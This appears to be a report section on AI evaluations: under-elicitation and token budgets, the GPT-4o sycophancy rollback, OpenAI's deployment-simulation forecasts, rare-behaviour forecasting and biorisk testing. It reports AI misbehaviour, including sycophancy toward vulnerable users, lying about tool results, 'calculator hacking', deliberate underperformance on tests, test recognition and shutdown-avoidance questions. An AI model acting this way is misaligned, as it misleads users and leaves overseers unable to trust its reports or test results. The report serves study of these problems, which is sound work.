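*New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* argued that the under-elicitation made Anthropic's results meaningless. That seems too strong, as the RE-Bench score had no threshold attached and other tests mattered more. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to the threshold on one of those tests, which involved removing near-duplicate entries from a file. Anthropic had decided that a model that succeeded in 20% of trials would no longer be safely below the capability level of concern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded in 4 of 30, two short of that threshold. On a set of hard software repairs, it solved 23% against a threshold of 50%, a comfortable margin unless better elicitation could more than double the score, as METR's set-up had on RE-Bench. These results don't make it likely that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do an entry-level researcher's job, which the tests were meant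 to rule out.

RE-Bench is now too easy for current models, so the comparison can't be repeated with them. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on METR's logs, lists a 97% success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 under pass-or-fail scoring.

### Raising the computing budget

Every test limits how long a model may work, usually by capping the number of tokens or steps. In 2024 this limit seldom mattered much, because models lost track of long tasks and wasted any extra tokens or steps. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular, found that the limit mattered more for models released from about November 2025.

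AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which would be a little over five points per doubling.

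Raising the inference budget has an uneven effect outside security. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised it for six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five other benchmarks. The last column below shows the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Raised to | Gain, points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
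| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | under 0.1 |

TerminalBench seems to have gained almost nothing, but only because testers already allow a lot of tokens there. Per doubling, it gained nearly as much as FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the limit. HealthBench really is flat. (The FrontierMath figure rests on just 12 problems and varied a great deal between models.)

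Some of these gains would be hard for a user to obtain. The models could submit up to 999 answers, and an attempt counted as correct if any of them was right. In half of the runs, the model was told whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting added 25 points with that feedback and 9 without it. A user with a difficult chemistry question usually wouldn't have such feedback, although someone attacking a computer would, because they can see whether an exploit works.

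The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimated time horizons at 80% reliability on its narrower security tasks. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14 hours.

This happens because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that a task needs thousands of tokens if it takes a person a minute, millions if it takes an hour and billions if it takes a week. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With a limit below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that would take an expert around 20 hours.

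Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so a test with a low limit underestimates their abilities by more. For models from the past year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, with the lower limit, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, or grew nearly sixfold in a year. If that trend were 60% steeper, horizons would double every 2.9 months and grow about seventeenfold in a year, though this is only an illustration because the two estimates cover different periods. Extrapolating the low-budget trend to predict when a model might reach a threshold would give a date that is much too late.

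### What better elicitation costs

Changing the prompt takes fewer resources than any other way of raising a score. The original buffer overflow prompt didn't say that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The work mostly takes staff time, spent reading failed attempts and guessing what would have helped. It is hard to know when to stop because, as *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (2025) points out, a pass rate doesn't show what further work would yield.

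Tools take much longer to develop. Naptime was about a year old when Project Zero published its results, and a new model may need different tools from the last one. Outside testers with early access rarely have that much time. When METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024, the models did no better than the best public model. But small changes to the tools had helped a lot and many of the remaining failures looked fixable, so METR "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities".

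Repeated attempts multiply the bill, and they help less than simple arithmetic suggests. GPT-4 Turbo solved 36% of the memory corruption puzzles on one Naptime attempt. If every puzzle had been equally hard and every attempt independent, ten attempts would have solved

$$1 - (1 - 0.36)^{10} \approx 0.99$$

of them. The real figure was 0.69, because some puzzles were easy for the model and others nearly hopeless. Repeated attempts also require a way to recognise the good one. Where that exists, the choice of scoring can change a result completely. Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, and about 0.72 once it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. OpenAI and Anthropic were then still counting a single attempt on such tasks, although Anthropic had once planned to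 allow ten.

Frontier developers can afford a bigger computing budget. AISI's attempts with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its security suite would cost $3,550 per model. But each further gain of the same size costs twice as much as the last. Irregular suggests dividing the cost of all attempts by the number of successes. This cost per success is high at small budgets because almost no attempts succeed, then falls, and then rises again as attempts that won't succeed keep running. The lowest point is a reasonable guide to what an attacker on a budget would spend, but a tester trying to find the most a model can do has to spend more.

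Fine-tuning demands the most of testers, who need access to the training process, good examples and a separate set of tasks to test on. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why it can still go wrong. If the training examples are too close to the test, the model may learn a new skill instead of revealing an old one. If they are too different, the training may not remove whatever held the model back. Human demonstrations can even make a model worse by teaching it to copy people when it has a better method of its own. Fine-tuning is still one of the main remedies when testers suspect a model is underperforming on purpose.

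No tester can push all of this to the limit, so readers need to know how far each one went. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, describing the full set-up, and comparing old and new models at the same budget. AISI published a protocol for elicitation experiments in 2025 and now tests frontier models at several budgets. It is also trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when more tokens stop helping models solve additional tasks. METR (2026) also holds that when a larger budget keeps raising the score, the metric has to account for that.

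Academic papers fall far short of this standard. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found that only 21% of the full-text articles they examined on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was on.

### Can a developer out-elicit every user?

When the risk is misuse, testers need only get more out of a model than attackers would, as Barnett and Thiergart noted. Redwood Research compares the two groups' labour and skill. A developer might hire 100 full-time contractors to play the attacker. They would probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might try the same thing, and each would probably be more skilled, so the terrorists should fail if the contractors do.

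A developer cannot count on getting more out of a model than every user will. Project Zero got far more out of GPT-4 Turbo than Meta had, and METR seems to have got more out of a Claude model than the company that made it. But Project Zero is an elite security team, and no lone amateur would have built Naptime. Both cases are consistent with the narrower claim that a well-funded developer can outdo amateurs if it really tries, which would take more than Meta's single question with no room for reasoning.

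The argument also assumes that the model and everything around it stay the same, which they rarely do. After Project Zero published Naptime's design, an amateur could copy it. Redwood Research answers that the developer can read the same papers, so it keeps its lead as long as it tests again. AISI lists changes that call for a new test, including new tools, longer inputs, access to fine-tuning and third-party agent software. Falling prices are another reason to retest, because an attack that only a state would pay for this year may later be within a criminal's budget, even if the model has not changed.

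A developer could instead add a safety margin for future improvements, but it would have to be very large. AISI made the best models' time horizons seven times longer by changing the budget, without improving any prompts or tools.

Retesting works only while the developer controls the model, and a fine-tuning service gives customers some of that control. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Google let customers fine-tune Gemini 1.5 without restrictions on the training data. Google had reported dangerous-capability tests only for the version with safeguards, which customers could easily remove. Bowen and colleagues want companies to test every model with and without its safeguards.

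The argument fails when weights are public, because anyone can fine-tune the model, attach new tools to it and spend as much as they like for as long as the files exist. Redwood Research doubts that any team could match the whole machine-learning research community. Keeping weights private also helps only for a limited time. In July 2026, AISI reported that leading open-weight models matched the cyber skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

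Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, so it had more reason than most developers to elicit its models' full capabilities in testing. Its next round of cyber tests was better documented but still flawed. Bowen and colleagues noticed that models Meta described as running without guardrails kept refusing requests, so the scores may again have been too low. Meta could have rerun its 2024 tests as soon as Project Zero published Naptime's methods, but by then people had been downloading Llama 3 for two months.

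## The GPT-4o sycophancy release and the attempt to forecast behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with them too readily, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. Sycophancy is a propensity rather than a new capability, but the case is relevant here because the update passed OpenAI's whole release process and the company recognised the fault only once the public was using it. A year later, OpenAI published a method for forecasting how often a new model will misbehave, and compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

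### What the update changed

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company makes such updates. The model writes replies to many prompts, a set of reward signals scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

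Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs-up signal probably increased the sycophancy, since people sometimes prefer a reply because it agrees with them. A shorter account from late April, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

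The new version praised people extravagantly, and Willison (2025) gave the example of an absurd business idea that it called genius. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI recognised this as a safety problem for people in poor mental health. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

### Why the update passed

OpenAI's automated tests covered skills such as mathematics and coding, as well as chat behaviour and personality, and the results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran safety tests, but those that could stop a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. None of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

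The company then ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who got the update seemed to like it. This result was probably accurate, but it couldn't reveal the fault, because the test measured users' approval and OpenAI had trained the update partly on that approval. A larger trial would hardly have helped. The fault was plain within two days of the full release, so the trial users had presumably met it many times.

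The only misgivings came from OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The company had to choose between their impressions and the favourable metrics, and it decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

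*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, gives a less flattering account of a company under heavy financial pressure. According to The Decoder's summary of the reporting, the update won the user trial because people came back to ChatGPT more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone had called the update sycophantic before launch. In both accounts, testers had reservations and management preferred the user data. But if the newspaper is right that testers named the fault, OpenAI overruled people who had found the problem before release, and better tests would have helped only if managers had been willing to act on the results.

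The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, conceded that GPT-4o had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

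The restored version was still somewhat sycophantic. The newspaper found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The April update is unlikely to explain all of these cases, because Altman was already receiving strange emails from captivated users in March.

By this report's standards, OpenAI never tested for sycophancy, at least not in a way that produced a number. It promised to add such tests, to let volunteers try some updates early, and to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good. But the next fault might be something other than sycophancy, which a sycophancy test would not catch.

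### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI's more general remedy is deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user.
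2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, in place of the one the older model gave.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. OpenAI adds any important ones to its list.
4. Another model grades every reply, using a fixed prompt for each fault on the list. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, the same grader goes through real conversations with the new model, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

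The study used about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from between August 2025 and March 2026. It covered 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly concerned honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files.

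The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers publicly registered their forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. GPT-5.4 had been out for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the following day. Outsiders can therefore check when OpenAI made these forecasts, which they could not do for GPT-4, but they still have to trust OpenAI's count of what happened afterwards.

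### One forecast worked through

One of the 20 faults is lying about tools, which means misreporting what a tool such as web search returned, or inventing a result. GPT-5.2 had done this in 65.0 of every 100,000 replies. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's old conversations, the grader found the fault in 198.2 of every 100,000 replies, so OpenAI forecast that the rate would triple. After release, GPT-5.4's rate was 206.8.

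Williams and colleagues measure the error as the larger rate divided by the smaller:

$$\frac{206.8}{198.2} \approx 1.04, \qquad \frac{206.8}{65.0} \approx 3.2$$

OpenAI forecast 1,982 lies about tools per million replies, and the actual rate was 2,068, so the forecast was off by a factor of 1.04. Assuming that nothing would change would have given a forecast of 650, which was off by a factor of 3.2.

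Chance alone could produce an error of 4%. The study had roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, so a rate of 198.2 per 100,000 amounts to about 396 cases. A count of that size typically varies by about 20, or 5%, from one random sample to the next.

This was one of the best forecasts. The table compares it with six others for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each prediction missed.

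| Fault | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Reinforcing delusions or mania | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
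| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

### How accurate the forecasts were

The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of about 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with the median error would be about 7 or 15. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

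In OpenAI's best-known result, the simulation correctly predicted whether a fault would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases (92%), which is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 64%. These were the cases, among nine kinds of forbidden content, in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's older method, which retests models on prompts that have caused problems before, got 7 of the same 13 right. When the change was smaller, the simulation was right in 8 of 14 cases, little better than chance.

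Getting the direction of a small change wrong does little harm. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot, so a developer looking at a new set of forecasts can't tell which ones deserve the 92%. (On all 20 faults, including those the older method doesn't cover, the figure for large changes was 84%.)

The simulation also did not predict GPT-5.4's rates better overall than assuming they would stay at GPT-5.2's level, although Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that it would. It was more accurate on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was no better, and the same was true of the original forecasts from before release. Many rates had hardly changed, so a forecast of no change was hard to beat. Among the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate on eight. It therefore seems most useful when an update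 changes a model's behaviour unexpectedly, as the GPT-4o update did.

The audit discovered one new fault, calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have revealed this before release, had it existed at the time. They knew of no other new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT during the period, so they could test the audit on only one new fault, which was fairly common. The simulation's estimate of how often GPT-5.4 would do the same thing was then wrong by a factor of 21.

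When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1% of the replayed ones and 5.4% of the real ones as tests, compared with almost 100% of ordinary evaluations. Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, is therefore less likely to have distorted the forecasts.

Sycophancy is not one of the 20 faults, so only the open-ended audit could have caught it in GPT-4o. It was common enough that a few thousand replayed conversations would probably have contained many examples, and an audit that looked for flattery would almost certainly have found it. OpenAI forecast that the two most closely related faults, encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, would become slightly less common with GPT-5.4, but both became more common. Neither forecast counts towards the 92%, because the older method has no comparable tests for these faults.

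One possible reason is that the simulation replaces only one reply. Everything earlier in the conversation comes from the older model, so a dependence that builds over weeks of talking to the new model cannot develop. In its first account of the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. However, Williams and colleagues report that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments.

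### Tools and private data

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations as well as GPT-5.2's. The replies to its own conversations should in principle have matched the real rates, apart from chance, but they didn't. Most of the largest errors came from this mismatch between the simulation and the live product. If OpenAI had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers mainly suspect differences in the software that generated the replies, which they say they have since fixed.

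Tools are a harder problem because a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading and changing files that no longer exist in the same form. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools. This model had a record of the original task, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to the network.

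The researchers tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model compared real and simulated runs and tried to pick the real one. Without the extra help, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the rate rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from a judge that can't tell the two apart. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks in this set-up, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. This tested how realistic the simulation was. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because the new model may take a different path through the task.

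OpenAI has continued to use the method for its agents. In September 2026, it reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the drop could come from graders having less reasoning to read, because they rely partly on a model's written reasoning to recognise deception, and Transformer reported that Astra writes far less of its reasoning down.

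Outside testers cannot run the same simulation because they don't have the conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to share them. Using 100,000 of these conversations, 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones. In the main study, the average error was a factor of 2.44 using WildChat and 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data.

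That is good enough to tell common faults from rare ones, and it lets outsiders compare models from different companies on the same conversations. It is much less useful for agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times larger on the six faults most closely tied to tool use and long tasks than on the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, and about two thirds of their sample had at most two user messages.

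### Forecasting what no test has seen

A simulation can only count faults that occur in it. OpenAI says its experiments cannot measure faults rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that occurs once in ten million replies would probably not appear in a simulation of a million replies, even if many users encountered it later.

Anthropic had published a way to estimate such risks in February 2025, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The same query can get different replies, so the paper uses each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. A query that produces the behaviour once in 10,000 tries looks harmless to a tester who tries it once. But the tester can estimate the probability by asking many times, or calculate the probability that the model gives to a particular harmful answer.

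Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one query in $n$ exceeds. For large $n$, Jones and colleagues found that it roughly follows

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

where $c$ and $k$ are positive constants. They estimate both from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small test, then use the formula for a much larger number of queries. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and working out how cold it must be further down.

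Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. In base-10 logarithms, the left side of the formula has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. It will fall by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold:

| Number of queries, $n$ | $-\log_{10} Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability, $Q(n)$ |
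|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

A tester who sent each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include about one that produces a failure roughly once in every 60 tries. From the test results alone, the tester could only put an upper bound on the risk, whereas this method gives an estimate.

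In tests of misuse, the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. Their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their set-ups, including some with only 100 test queries, it was that close 72% of the time. The forecasts erred more often on the cautious side and were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. The researchers also tested whether different system prompts would lead a model to choose answers that involved behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. On these multiple-choice questions, the average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

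A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean a true rate of 0.1% or 10%. OpenAI's typical error was much smaller, a factor of 1.5, but OpenAI was counting faults that had already appeared in its simulation, while Anthropic was estimating the risk from queries it had not yet tried. Anthropic's evidence is also further from real use, because its 90,000 queries came from a Claude model and the researchers never compared a forecast with what happened after a release. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this directly would be impractical.

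### When people change how they use a model

Both methods assume that people will ask a new model much the same things as before. Jones and colleagues studied only an increase in the number of queries, and they point out that real attackers adapt to the model they are attacking. OpenAI's conversations come from users of an older model, who had no reason to attempt tasks that model could not do. A new tool, a news event or the start of the school year can also change what people ask.

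So far, this has caused smaller errors in OpenAI's forecasts than the flaws in the simulation itself. But all four models in its study belonged to the same series and were released within about seven months, and Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the forecasts would stay accurate if models' abilities changed suddenly. The rate of a fault often varied more from week to week in the same model than from one model to the next. The researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

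A simulation of GPT-4o based on year-old conversations would have contained too few of the exchanges in which flattery could do the most harm. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier.

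## Biology: safeguards switched on because danger could not be ruled out

OpenAI could check its forecasts of ChatGPT's behaviour against real conversations, but developers cannot check forecasts about biological weapons in the same way, because attacks are very rare and nobody can ethically stage a realistic one. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model with stronger safeguards because they could not show that it was safe without them. In tests that year, models matched leading virologists on a written exam years earlier than experts had expected, but gave novices little measurable help in a real laboratory.

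### How developers assess biological risk

Knowledge tests are the cheapest method. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from the biosecurity group SecureBio, asks how to fix laboratory experiments that have gone wrong. In its standard form, each question lists several statements, and an answer counts only if it picks out all the true ones. Experts averaged 22%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave only to selected partners.

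In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours with a model, usually a helpful-only version, and judge how much it would help an attacker. Anthropic's experts score the help from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights that few experts could provide. They also score whether the resulting plan could work, from 0 to 3. These scores depend heavily on who gives them. Several experts found the model helped most with subjects they knew least, and one warned that people may miss its mistakes in those subjects.

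Uplift trials come closest to testing whether a model is dangerous, because they measure what people achieve with its help. Most end with a written plan rather than laboratory work, and they are usually small. Zhang, Knight and colleagues point out in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) that some earlier trials had only 8 to 10 participants.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

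Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of protections than it had used for any earlier model. Separate models scanned users' requests and Claude's replies, and blocked a narrow range of content about biological weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around these filters and tightened its defences against theft of the model's weights.

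Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use such weapons. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives two main reasons for thinking that Opus 4 might provide that much help. It did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the tests, and some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved less, and Anthropic judged that it was not near the threshold.

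Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 needed the protections and said it might remove them later. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said the risk of helping a novice terrorist was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

Anthropic based the decision only partly on the test results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it had already decided to apply these safeguards to its next top model, even if it had not yet shown that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to start learning from experience with them. The decision is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it would be if the test results had been the only reason for it.

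Two months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product rated High for biological risk. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already just short of the High level, and that several small improvements could together be enough to reach it.

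| Test | ChatGPT agent's result | Comparison with experts |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | No better than earlier models | Above the average of 40% |
| Correcting faulty laboratory protocols, written answers | Best of the models tested | Below the median of 42% |
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | Some gain from web browsing | Above the 80th percentile (63%), below the experts' consensus answers (80%) |
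| Ten hard questions that need a literature search | 4 right, compared with 1.5 for o3 | None given |

SecureBio ran the last of these tests by hand. It also tried to compare the agent with o3 on other questions, but the product changed during testing and began to answer after a single short step of reasoning. The agent scored below o3, but because of this change, the comparison is weak evidence of how well the agent would perform as OpenAI had designed it.

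OpenAI also had seven experts use a helpful-only version for three to five hours each. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience. They expected novices, the group OpenAI's threshold concerns, to benefit least, because novices would still lack practical skill and judgement, and the model made mistakes that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. But they did worry about a resourceful novice who kept trying. OpenAI used the same precautionary wording for GPT-5 in August.

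### What "cannot rule out" means

Anthropic could not show that Opus 4 was safely below its threshold, and OpenAI had not established that ChatGPT agent was above its own. Either statement could be true whether the chance that the model was dangerous was 5% or 60%.

Anthropic's policy requires the safeguards if a model reaches a threshold, or if the company has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it. That determination gets harder as models improve, because most of the tests were rule-out evaluations, which can show that a model is far enough below the threshold only if the model fails them.

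Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testers see a 20% chance that a new model could really help a novice make a weapon. Every model that could do so passes their test, but so do 60% of the models that could not. If the new model fails, the testers can stop worrying. If it passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes

$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.6} \approx 0.29$$

A pass therefore raises the estimate only from 20% to 29%. If 95% of harmless models pass, the estimate rises to just 21%, so the test provides almost no information. By 2025, some tests were nearly this uninformative. Even GPT-4o, by then an old model, beat the average expert on OpenAI's multiple-choice virology questions.

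Neither company claimed its model was dangerous. The tests gave no usable measurement of what a novice could do with either model, so stronger safeguards were reasonable.

### A forecast that was more than five years too late

Experts have also struggled to predict when models would do well on these tests. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. Most participants expected that AI would not outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio then found that OpenAI's o3 matched top-performing virologists in April 2025, a few months after the survey.

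Part of the error was probably about models that already existed. OpenAI's o1, the predecessor of o3, scored 35% on the VCT, already well above the average expert's 22%, according to results cited in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025).

The median expert in the survey also put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if a model matched the top virology team by early 2026. Models met that condition, but experts do not seem to have raised their estimates fivefold. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later asked 77 forecasters and experts about a similar risk, and the median was again 0.3%. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different definitions, so this comparison is rough.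 Still, people may have taken the test score less seriously once a model had reached it.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest direct test of whether models help novices took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and the other 76 to use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

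The participants worked alone in up to 39 sessions of four hours each. Their five tasks modelled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless gene therapy virus as a stand-in. They received a goal for each task, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials, some of them irrelevant, but no instructions. The researchers registered the main outcome measure in advance, and the people who judged the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents AI developers, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

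The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that models helped or hindered participants.

With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

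The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% compared with 62.5%). The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with models than without.

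Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that models multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A tenfold effect on such tasks is therefore very unlikely, but models could still more than double the chance of success.

The result surprised most of the people whom Parry and colleagues had asked to predict it:

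| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

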